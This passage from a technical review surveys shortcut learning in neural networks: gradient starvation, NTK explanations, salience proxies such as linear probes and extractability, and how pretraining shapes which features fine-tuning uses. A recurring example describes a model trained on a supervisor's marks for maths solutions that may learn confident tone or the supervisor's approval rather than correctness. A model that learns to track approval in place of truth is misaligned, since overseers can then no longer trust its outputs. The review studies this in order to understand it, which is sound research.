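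Size can have the same effect in a picture. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two values, and trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to classify the pictures. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue.

They also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network of this kind has no bias towards the more available feature. A network with ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α × μ. Because μ follows from the predictivity, one can work out how much more available a shortcut must be before it outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time:

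| Predictivity of the shortcut | μ | Availability needed, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | more than 1 |
| 80% | 0.84 | more than 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.52 | more than 2.4 |
| 60% | 0.25 | more than 5.1 |

These thresholds are only a rough guide because the derivation replaces the true formula for ReLU networks with a simpler curve and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. The derivation shows which feature the network prefers, but not how strongly.

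Researchers cannot directly set the availability of a feature in natural photographs. Hermann and colleagues used pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than the optimal classifier's. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. Inferring availability from the network's behaviour alone would be circular, so they also altered the pictures. Networks classified the birds with mismatched backgrounds better when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour.

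### Gradient starvation

These experiments show that networks often neglect a harder feature, but not how training produces this. A common explanation is gradient starvation, a term that Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. It depends on the usual loss function for classification, cross-entropy, which penalizes a network less the more confident it is in the right answer. The process has four steps:

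1. At the start, the network is unsure about every example, so every example has a large gradient, meaning that it pushes strongly on the weights.
2. The weights that extract the easy feature change fastest, and the network soon classifies most examples correctly with its help.
3. As the network becomes confident about an example, the gradient from that example shrinks towards zero.
4. The harder feature occurs in the same examples, so the weights that would extract it now receive almost no push, and the network stops learning it.

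The effect appears even in a linear model with two features. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Feature A has the value 4y and feature B the value y, so both predict the label perfectly, but A is four times as large. The model's output is w_A × A + w_B × B, and both weights start at zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of its feature, so w_A always grows four times as fast as w_B. Since A is four times as large as B, it contributes 16 times as much to the output.

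When the output reaches 5, the model is 99.3% confident, and the gradient from each example has fallen to about 1/75 of its initial strength. A contributes 4.7 of that output and B only 0.3. If training stops there and A and B point to opposite answers on a new input, the model follows A with 98.8% confidence. If A is missing, the model is only 57% confident based on B. If B had been the only feature, training to the same confidence would have raised its contribution to 5.

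Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a similar result for a small non-linear network under strong simplifying assumptions. Suppose every example of a class contains one feature, only 10% also contain a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. If training stops when the network is at least 99.99% confident about every example of that class, it is at most 72% confident about an input with only the second feature. The second feature perfectly indicates the class when present, but every example that contains it also contains the first feature, which the network learns faster.

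Researchers tested the idea on real images by brightening all the dog photographs in a training set and darkening all the cat photographs. The trained network classified altered test photographs with 100% accuracy but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing. The training photographs still showed whiskers and ears, but brightness was enough to fit the labels.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined the idea formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data reduces the network's response to j at the end of training. In a simplified model of a very wide network with cross-entropy loss, they proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when learning one affects learning the other. They also showed that a small change in the data can cause starvation. In one example, two classes of points in a plane needed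 a curved boundary, and the network learned one that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard methods of preventing overfitting restored the curved boundary.

One of the best-known demonstrations that networks prefer easy features to more reliable ones is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures, then reversed the association in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. But the researchers had also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that recognised every digit would have matched only 75% of the training labels. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than the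 digit's shape did, and a statistically optimal classifier would have relied on it too.

Starvation can also be useful. If the easy feature still works on new inputs, a network that learns nothing else has less opportunity to fit accidental details of its training examples. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the bad case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book just by finding the arrow. Learning to do this is harmless in itself, but afterwards training no longer pushes the network to learn chess.

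If this explanation is right, a network should learn the hard feature when it can't use the easy one instead. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network with a separate output for each of two features. One output had to copy a single input, and the other had to give the parity of four other inputs. The network learned both perfectly. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its internal activations, and that share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

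Gradient starvation doesn't explain everything in these experiments. In Shah and colleagues' last dataset, the linear coordinate didn't determine the label for one example in ten, and training on those examples should have kept moving the network towards using the slabs. The high training scores suggest that the network fitted those examples individually, after which they too stopped changing the weights.

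### Shortcuts as the patterns a network learns fastest

A more recent account describes the whole process with the neural tangent kernel. When training adjusts the weights to raise a network's output on one input, the outputs on other inputs change as well. The kernel measures how strongly each pair of inputs is linked in this way:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f is the network's output, and ∇f(x) lists how much f(x) would change if each weight changed slightly. If ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′) are similar, a training step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. For a linear model, k(x, x′) is the dot product x · x′.

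The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the inputs that the network learns independently of one another. For example, one pattern might be high for every picture with a watery background and low for the rest. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. In a very wide network trained with squared error and learning rate η, the fraction of a pattern still unlearned after time t is e^(−ηλt), so a pattern with five times the eigenvalue is learned five times as fast.

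*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses this to explain shortcuts that arise because most training examples share a misleading feature. The paper treats the data as clusters of points and analyses a linear network. A cluster with more examples produces a pattern with a larger eigenvalue. Suppose two large clusters each contain 45% of the examples and fit the shortcut, while two small ones each contain 5% and go against it. Let the cluster centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, with a variance of 0.05 in every direction within each cluster. The eigenvalues are then 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 for the large clusters and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 for the small ones. By the time the network has learned 99% of a large cluster's pattern, it has learned only 60% of a small one's.

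Longer training does not remove the imbalance. In the fully trained network, the weight of a cluster's direction is the cluster's share of the data divided by the direction's eigenvalue. This gives 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 for the large clusters and 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 for the small ones. If the points in each cluster were identical, all the weights would be 1. The lasting preference therefore comes from both the spread within the clusters and their unequal sizes.

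This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' theorem that linear networks have no availability bias. Part of the difference is that the theorem assumes the spread is small, while Lim and colleagues argue that it is not small in real data. The two groups also measure different things. Hermann and colleagues compare how sensitive a network's predictions are to the availability of each feature, and find no difference between features in a linear network. Lim and colleagues calculate how much weight each direction has after training. Those weights are the best a linear network can achieve on the training distribution, so the network relies on the shortcut because doing so improves its predictions on that distribution.

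Their analysis also implies that overconfidence, which leads to gradient starvation, is only one cause of shortcut learning. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed penalizing large outputs to keep a network from becoming confident enough for its gradients to vanish. Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, as this penalty becomes very strong, the boundary between the classes approaches the one that squared error produces. That boundary still favours the large clusters, even though the penalty prevents overconfidence.

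The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Lim and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained it on the bird pictures and on photographs of celebrities. They found that shortcut labels lined up better than the true labels with the kernel's fastest-learned patterns. They had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so it is unsurprising that its predictions matched them, but the labels' alignment with the kernel is a separate finding. They also warn that the eigenvalues may not predict a feature's final influence. Moving a cluster's centre further from the origin speeds up learning but can reduce that direction's weight in the trained network.

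### A harder feature can settle what an easy one leaves open

Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the photographs because the digit determined the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) changed the pairing so that the digit only narrowed the label to two options. Every training picture with a 1 showed a car or a cat, and every picture with the other digit showed a truck or a dog. The label was always the object in the photograph, so a network that used only the digit could get at most half the labels right.

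Du then tested the network on pictures that combined the digits and photographs freely. When the digit was a 1, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. But it used the photograph to choose between those two answers, and labeled 99% of the dogs that appeared with a 1 as cats. Over all the test pictures, it named the right object only 49.24% of the time but distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time. A network trained on the photographs alone scored 87.75% and 98.30%.

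The easy feature therefore took priority without excluding the harder one. The network learned enough about the photographs to determine what the digit left unresolved about the label, and had little reason to learn how cats differ from dogs. Some of the information that distinguishes them may have been missing from its final activations. When Du retrained only the last layer on pictures with the correct labels and no misleading digits, accuracy rose to 68.12%, still well below the accuracy of the network trained on photographs alone. Du notes that such a clean hierarchy may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

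For the mathematical solutions, this means that a model may learn little about correctness if tone predicts nearly every label. But if half the confident solutions in the training set are wrong, tone can't predict their labels, and the model has to learn a feature that does. It might still learn only enough to recognize the kinds of mistake that occur in short solutions.

### The direction of a feature also matters

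A straight boundary is not always easier for a network to learn than a curved one, even though it is simpler by almost any definition. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) placed two classes on two concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space and filled the other dimensions with noise. A sufficiently wide fully connected network with at least one hidden layer could learn the circular boundary at any orientation of the plane, but ResNet-18, a much larger network, seldom generalized when the plane was randomly oriented.

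The explanation is how the architecture responds to its input before training. Movahedi and colleagues averaged over many random sets of weights to find the directions in which a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. A fully connected network is about equally sensitive in all directions. Convolution, which applies the same small filter across a picture, and pooling, which averages neighbouring results, make a network far more sensitive in some directions than in others. Early in training, the network's sensitivity changes mainly in directions where it is already high and the data vary. A feature that lies along a direction where the network is less sensitive is hard to learn, even if its boundary is a straight line.

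Movahedi and colleagues then gave networks a choice between a linear feature and a pair of circles. They kept the circles in strong directions, meaning those to which the architecture was sensitive, and moved the linear feature from strong directions to weak ones. When the linear feature lay in a strong direction, the networks used it and ignored the circles, as Shah and colleagues would have predicted. As its direction became weaker, the convolutional networks relied increasingly on the circles, even though a straight boundary would still have separated the classes.

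Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that the usual advantage of easy features can shrink or reverse with some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task. The number of thresholds or straight pieces therefore predicts which feature a network prefers only when the competing features are otherwise about equally accessible to that network.

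## What it means for a concept to be salient in a pretrained model

Pretraining makes some features more accessible than others before developers fine-tune a model. As a working definition, a concept is more salient the less training it takes to make the model's output depend on it. Burns and colleagues listed "a good definition of 'salience'" among the problems they left open, and suggested that eliciting a salient concept should not require changing the model too much. Researchers use several proxies for salience, and these can give conflicting results, partly because a model can contain a concept that has no effect on its output.

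### Represented, readable and used

A model represents a concept if some calculation, however complicated, can recover the concept from the model's activations. The concept is readable if a simple calculation, such as a linear probe, can recover it. The model uses the concept if changing only the concept changes the model's output.

Suppose two activations can each be +1 or −1, and a concept holds when they are equal. The two activations determine the concept, but it isn't linearly readable, because no straight line puts more than three of the four possible combinations on the correct side. If the next layer passes on only the product of the two activations, a linear probe on that layer reads the concept perfectly. If the layer after that multiplies the product by zero, the model's output doesn't depend on the concept.

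*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that when a probe scores low, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it. Even a high score does not show that the model relies on the concept. To test that, researchers have to intervene by changing the concept in the input, or editing the activations that carry it, and checking whether the output changes.

A feature can influence a model's output even when a probe recovers it poorly, and the reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects, which divide a picture into patches and keep separate activations for each patch. In the middle layers, patches containing objects influenced the model's answer, although a probe could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe recovered the count from these patches accurately,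 but they no longer influenced the answer. A plausible explanation is that the model had by then copied the count to the place from which it produces its output.

The pattern of a system's representations may reveal very little about what the system computes. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, illustrate this with an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

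### Readable features that lose to a rival

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can learn the intended concept and still give the wrong answer. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify photographs and trained it to tell land birds from water birds. In one version of the training set, every bird appeared on its matching background, land or water. On test pictures that combined birds and backgrounds freely, the network's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 38.4%. When they put the same birds on plain grey, it rose to 94%, almost as high as for a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

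The network could therefore recognise the birds, and it did so when no conflicting background was present. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for each class was roughly the sum of a bird score and a background score. On a mismatched picture, the background score was often larger. A network can thus use a concept to a greater or lesser degree, and a concept that contributes to every output can still rarely determine the result.

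They also revisited Shah and colleagues' pictures, in which a digit appears above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%, because the network followed the digit whenever the two halves disagreed. That accuracy shows only that the digit determined the output. To test whether the network had also learned to represent the lower half, they fitted a logistic regression to its final activations, using pictures in which the halves were unrelated. The regression identified the lower image with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much less well with cars and trucks, the hardest pair. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training pictures, the activations contained good information about cars and trucks too.

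This suggests that the problem can be reduced with little compute by replacing the network's last layer with one fitted on a small set of pictures in which the rival feature no longer predicts the label. On the standard bird dataset, where 95% of training pictures had matching backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most pictures.

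Later work only partly supports the claim in the title of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical and other data and found that the retrained networks were still susceptible to misleading features. Kirichenko and colleagues' own results also show a limit. Retraining the last layer on pictures without texture raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

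The remedy also requires correctly labelled examples for which the intended concept and its rival imply different labels. The supervisor of the mathematical solutions could collect examples that separate correctness from tone, but not any that separate correctness from the supervisor's own approval.

### Five proxies

To measure salience directly, researchers would have to fine-tune a model for each concept and test whether its output had come to depend on that concept. Most use proxies that take less work. The table applies five common ones to the mathematical solutions.

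| Proxy | What a researcher would do |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | Fit a linear probe to the activations for labelled solutions and measure its accuracy on new ones |
| Extractability | Train a classifier on more and more labelled solutions and add up the bits it needs to encode the labels |
| Prominence | Measure how much of the variation in the activations correctness accounts for |
| Success when prompted | Ask the model whether each solution is correct, without training it |
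| Recall | Test whether the model can complete single facts, such as "91 is divisible by" |

A linear probe can accurately read features that have little to do with a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model that they had instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

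Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the activations. Removing those that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the model, but most of the features that lined up best with it contributed little to the output. In a test on 800 statements, removing the influential features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so these features did not simply make the model truthful.

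How researchers fit a probe also affects which direction it finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes without a penalty on large weights tend to pick out directions that fail the intervention test, and recommends choosing the penalty by how well the resulting direction passes it. A high probe score need not reflect anything the network has learned, since Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A probe can also miss what a model is able to do. On a selection of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, linear probes fitted to true labels averaged 72%, while fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning can also make a concept more readable, even when the labels are weak.

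Extractability reflects both how much data the probe needs and how accurate it becomes. Its weakness is that the total number of bits also includes label noise. Suppose a classifier finds a feature after 20 labels, at 1 bit each, but 10% of all labels are wrong. Every further label then adds an average of 0.47 bits, even if the classifier identifies the feature perfectly. The total for 1,000 labels is about 480 bits, of which only 20 come from finding the feature.

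Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, correct for this by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final model. Marty and colleagues did much the same to estimate the length of a rule, but Donoway, Joren and colleagues measure that number on new data. In the example, the excess is only about 11 bits. Of all these measures, this one comes closest to the working definition of salience, because it counts how much a model absorbs from its training data. But it applies to a whole task, so if tone and correctness both fit the labels, it doesn't show which one the model learned.

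A model can compute two features equally well but devote very different shares of its activations to them, so a feature's prominence is a poor guide to how well the model computes it. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network with separate outputs for an easy and a hard feature, and it made no mistakes on either. When they kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. Methods that look for the most prominent features without labels may therefore miss a concept the model computes reliably.

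The features a network learns most easily are not always the most prominent in its activations. On pictures of single objects, ResNets learned colour fastest, but shape accounted for more of the variation in their activations. Prominence can still influence later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had mastered both an easy and a hard feature. When both features predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

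Prompting involves no training, so success seems to show that a concept is already highly salient. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that prompts with five solved examples worked poorly for most model sizes but became competitive with fine-tuning for the largest models. They warn that the pretraining text may have contained similar questions, which would make the tasks unusually easy to elicit. Failure is also hard to interpret, since Donoway and colleagues note that a model with a hidden ability may behave just like one that lacks it.

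Prompted behaviour also depends on any training after pretraining. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts whose examples fitted two rules at once. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the version with only pretraining tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while the version also trained to follow instructions tended to judge whether the sentence really followed.

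Recall is the narrowest of the five proxies because it tests only whether a model can state a fact. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact "inert" if a model can recall it but cannot build on it in a given task, and "active" if the model can build on it.

### Predicting which feature fine-tuning will use

A proxy for salience is useful only if it predicts what a model learns, and a probe's accuracy is not enough to predict this. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Yet McCoy and colleagues' BERT models judged sentence pairs by word overlap, even though one in ten of the training pairs with overlapping words contradicted the overlap rule.

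Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities together determine whether a fine-tuned model relies on the intended concept or a rival feature. The first is relative extractability, the number of bits it takes to learn the rival divided by the number it takes to learn the intended concept, so a ratio above 1 means the intended concept is easier to learn. They measured the bits by fine-tuning all the model's weights on each feature separately, so the ratio reflects how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature when nothing competes with it. The second is evidence, the share of training examples that have the rival feature without the intended concept and therefore show that the rival is unreliable.

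The first test used a small network with no pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The rival concept was whether the number 2 occurred in the sequence. When the intended concept was whether the number 1 occurred, which is about as easy to learn, the network made no errors once the rival gave the wrong label for 0.1% of the training examples. When the intended concept was whether the first and last numbers were the same, the network kept making errors even when the rival was wrong for a large share of the examples. Encoding 200,000 labels with this concept took about 398,000 bits, twice as many as guessing would take. Classifiers trained on few examples make confident mistakes that inflate these figures, so the figures are more reliable for ranking features than for measuring how much they differ.

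Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs that each matched an intended concept with a rival. In one pair, the intended concept was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the rival was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical and leaves only the rival. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither, and they varied the share of rival-only sentences from 0% to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share at which the model became nearly perfect.

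The models needed less evidence against the rival concept when the intended concept was more extractable relative to it. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended concept was easier to extract than its rival, the models learned it even if no example counted against the rival. BERT and T5 could learn every intended concept in isolation, so their failures came from competition between concepts. In most cases, relative extractability predicted the outcome better than the extractability of either concept alone, so whether a concept is salient enough for a model to learn it depends on how salient its rivals are.

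For the mathematical solutions, a confidently worded solution that the supervisor marks as wrong is evidence against tone. No solution can be evidence against the supervisor's approval, because the supervisor assigns the marks. If Lovering and colleagues' account applies, whether the model learns correctness or approval therefore depends only on their relative extractability, at least while the supervisor makes no mistakes.

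Developers also fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce text that scores well. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the same account in this setting. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded positive continuations when a certain feature was present and negative ones when it was absent. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the rival feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

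When the training prompts never separated the two features, the model earned more reward on test prompts that did separate them when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to its rival. Harder features required more training prompts that contained only the rival. For the model to score well on such prompts, they had to make up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces. The results were less clear for test prompts with only the intended feature, which never occurred in training. Adding rival-only training prompts helped with these in the rating task but mostly not in the others.

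The space-counting task also shows that an apparent success can be misleading. With 50% of rival-only prompts, only a quarter of the training prompts contained the intended feature. The model's reward on prompts with both features then dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suspect that it had learned to write negative reviews whatever the prompt. That policy gets full reward on rival-only prompts without using the intended feature. They also discarded runs in which the model didn't learn a good policy for prompts with neither feature. Their results support the account, but the experiments used small models and one rival feature at a time. Neither group varied how extractable a feature was to see whether that changed which feature the model used.

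### From Paris to crab

Mehri and Schütze tested whether linear readability predicts how well a model extends an unnamed concept. They took a relation the model learned in pretraining, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places, including Paris, without mentioning continents or the replacement rule. If the model answers "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it must have used information about Munich from pretraining.

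The training prompts present the new facts as details from a novel, so that they do not contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Each fact appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. After 20 passes through the data, every model labelled all of its training subjects correctly. A model could do this by memorising each subject separately, but that would not help it label a new place. Accuracy on held-out subjects therefore measures how far the model went beyond memorising.

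To measure readability, they took the pretrained model's activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Paris", before any fine-tuning. They kept the 16 directions in which the activations varied most and fitted a linear classifier to predict the original answer. They scored the classifier on subjects left out of the fit and subtracted the score for always giving the most frequent answer. Because the classifier uses only 16 directions, a relation must be somewhat prominent as well as readable to score well.

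The experiment tested 70 relations, such as the headquarters of companies and the population bands of towns, in eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the readability of a relation correlated with accuracy on held-out subjects at 0.87 to 0.92, so a linear fit would account for about 76% to 85% of the variation between relations. The choice of arbitrary words made little difference. When Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment on one model with 13 other kinds of word in place of animals, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

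Readable relations might generalize well for some other reason. They might have fewer possible answers or more training subjects, involve subjects that occur more often in pretraining text, or simply be ones that the model recalls better. With all four of these factors held constant statistically, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. Recall was a weaker predictor:

| Predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects | Correlation alone | Correlation after controlling for the other predictor |
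|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Each wrong label corresponds to a wrong answer in the original relation, so a model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed it in Asia. Mehri and Schütze compared 37,571 such errors with the answers that the probe and the pretrained model had ranked highest for the same subject. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. The pretrained model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3%. Differences between relations can't explain these results, because the evidence concerns individual subjects. But about two thirds of the errors matched neither source or had a different explanation.

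Mehri and Schütze's result is the strongest evidence so far that a measurement taken before fine-tuning can predict how a language model will generalize. It is still a correlation, because they did not make a relation more readable and then check whether it generalized better. Some unmeasured property could explain both the readability and the generalization. They also gave every model the same ample amount of training, so they tested whether a model extends a concept but not how little training it needs to do so.

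This experiment differs from the supervisor's problem in two other ways. First, every training label was correct, and the main alternative to the intended concept was memorisation. A supervisor who makes mistakes introduces a rival concept that fits the labels better than the truth does and, unlike memorisation, gives definite answers on new inputs. Second, the concepts were stored facts about named things, such as Paris being in Europe, whereas the soundness of a proof has to be worked out for each proof. It is an open question whether readability predicts generalization equally well for concepts like soundness, or for values such as honesty.

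## How pretraining changes which features a model uses first

Researchers study how pretraining makes a model prefer one feature to another by comparing models pretrained on different text or by testing one model at many points during pretraining. The amount, content and order of the text all affect the preference, which develops less steadily than early studies suggested.

### Grammar against surface cues

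Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied how the amount of pretraining text affects which features a model uses. They built 20 tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. The surface features included whether a sentence contains the word "the" and whether every word starts with a capital letter. One grammatical feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing". To detect it, a model has to identify the main verb, since other verbs in the sentence may also end in "-ing".

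In the task that paired "the" with "-ing", every training sentence labelled 1 had both features and every sentence labelled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two. Warstadt and colleagues scored each model from −1 (it always followed the surface feature) to +1 (it always followed the grammatical feature).

They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with three versions each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each of the 13 models with three learning rates on nine single-feature control tasks and the 20 paired tasks. Each paired task had four versions, in which 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences had only one of the two features and a label that followed the grammar. That made 13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 runs.

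In the control tasks, where no other feature competed, most models could learn most of the features. The exceptions were two grammatical features that models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned poorly. Warstadt and colleagues excluded the runs in which a model had failed the relevant control. Even in the remaining runs, when a grammatical feature and a surface feature both fit every label, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the grammatical feature, and it still used the surface feature much of the time.

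| Words of pretraining text | Share of disambiguating examples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | partly switched at 0% |

In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalization, just 10 disambiguating sentences out of 10,000 were enough for RoBERTa-base to use the grammatical feature, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models learned to compute grammatical features early in pretraining, but they needed far more text before they used those features by default.

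Most models favoured grammar over sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but capitalization, another surface feature, competed strongly with grammar. The study tested no model pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so it can't show exactly where the change occurs. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages that the other models hadn't seen, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

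### What the text contains

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, found that the kind of pretraining text matters too. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to convert statements into questions. Changing "The newt has eaten" to "Has the newt eaten?" fits two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules give different results for "The newt that can swim has eaten", where the first rule produces "Can the newt that swim has eaten?"

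The models generally scored 100% on ordinary test sentences within 500 training steps, so only sentences on which the rules give different answers showed which rule they had learned. Mueller and Linzen pretrained some models on 5 million words of speech addressed to children. Pretraining on this simple language produced a preference for the grammatical rule with about a tenth of the text required when pretraining on web pages or Wikipedia.

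Among models pretrained on the same web text, adding layers raised accuracy much more per extra parameter than widening the existing layers did. Mueller and Linzen had expected this, because a deeper network can apply more operations in sequence and so may represent nested clauses more easily.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced a similar preference to training data with clauses embedded in the middle of others, as in "the newt that the yak admired slept". Models trained on such data learned grammatical rules, while models trained on less complex data learned rules about word order. The data also had to contain many different sentence structures, or the models memorized individual patterns instead of learning any rule.

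This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the advantage of speech addressed to children, because Mueller and Linzen compared whole genres, which differ in many ways at once, while Qin and colleagues looked at specific properties of the sentences. Neither result implies that simple or complex text is better in general.

### Choosing between rules in a prompt

When a model infers a rule from examples in a prompt, its weights do not change, so any preference between two rules that fit the examples must come from earlier training.

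*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) tested how well models and people use examples to decide between two features. For instance, the label for "The duck is in the canyon" might depend on the animal or on the outdoor location. Each participant labelled up to 20 sentences and saw the correct answer after each one. As the examples accumulated, they ruled out one of the two features.

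The best model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further with human feedback, did better than the human participants, but the largest version without that training did worse. Feedback training made a smaller model worse, so neither size nor feedback was enough alone. All the models did much worse than an ideal learner that labels every sentence correctly as soon as the examples rule out one feature.

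Tamkin and colleagues then took the largest model that had not been trained with feedback and fine-tuned it on 272 prompts in which two features initially competed. The fine-tuned model matched the feedback-trained model, even on features that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance. The model had apparently learned to use the examples that separate two features, a more general skill than detecting any particular feature.

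The experiment also suggests that models may not notice the features that stand out to people. In another test, participants saw only two labelled sentences and an instruction that did not name the relevant feature. When that feature was negation, people still labelled every new sentence correctly, while the models showed no preference for labelling by negation.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* tested two versions of GPT-3 with prompts whose 16 examples were consistent with either of two features. With film and restaurant reviews, both versions were much more likely to use sentiment than the review's length, its final punctuation mark or the presence of the word "food". One line of code could detect any of those last three features, so the feature these models use first is not the one that is simplest to compute from the text. With online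 comments, however, neither version clearly favored toxicity or rival features such as the religion or gender mentioned.

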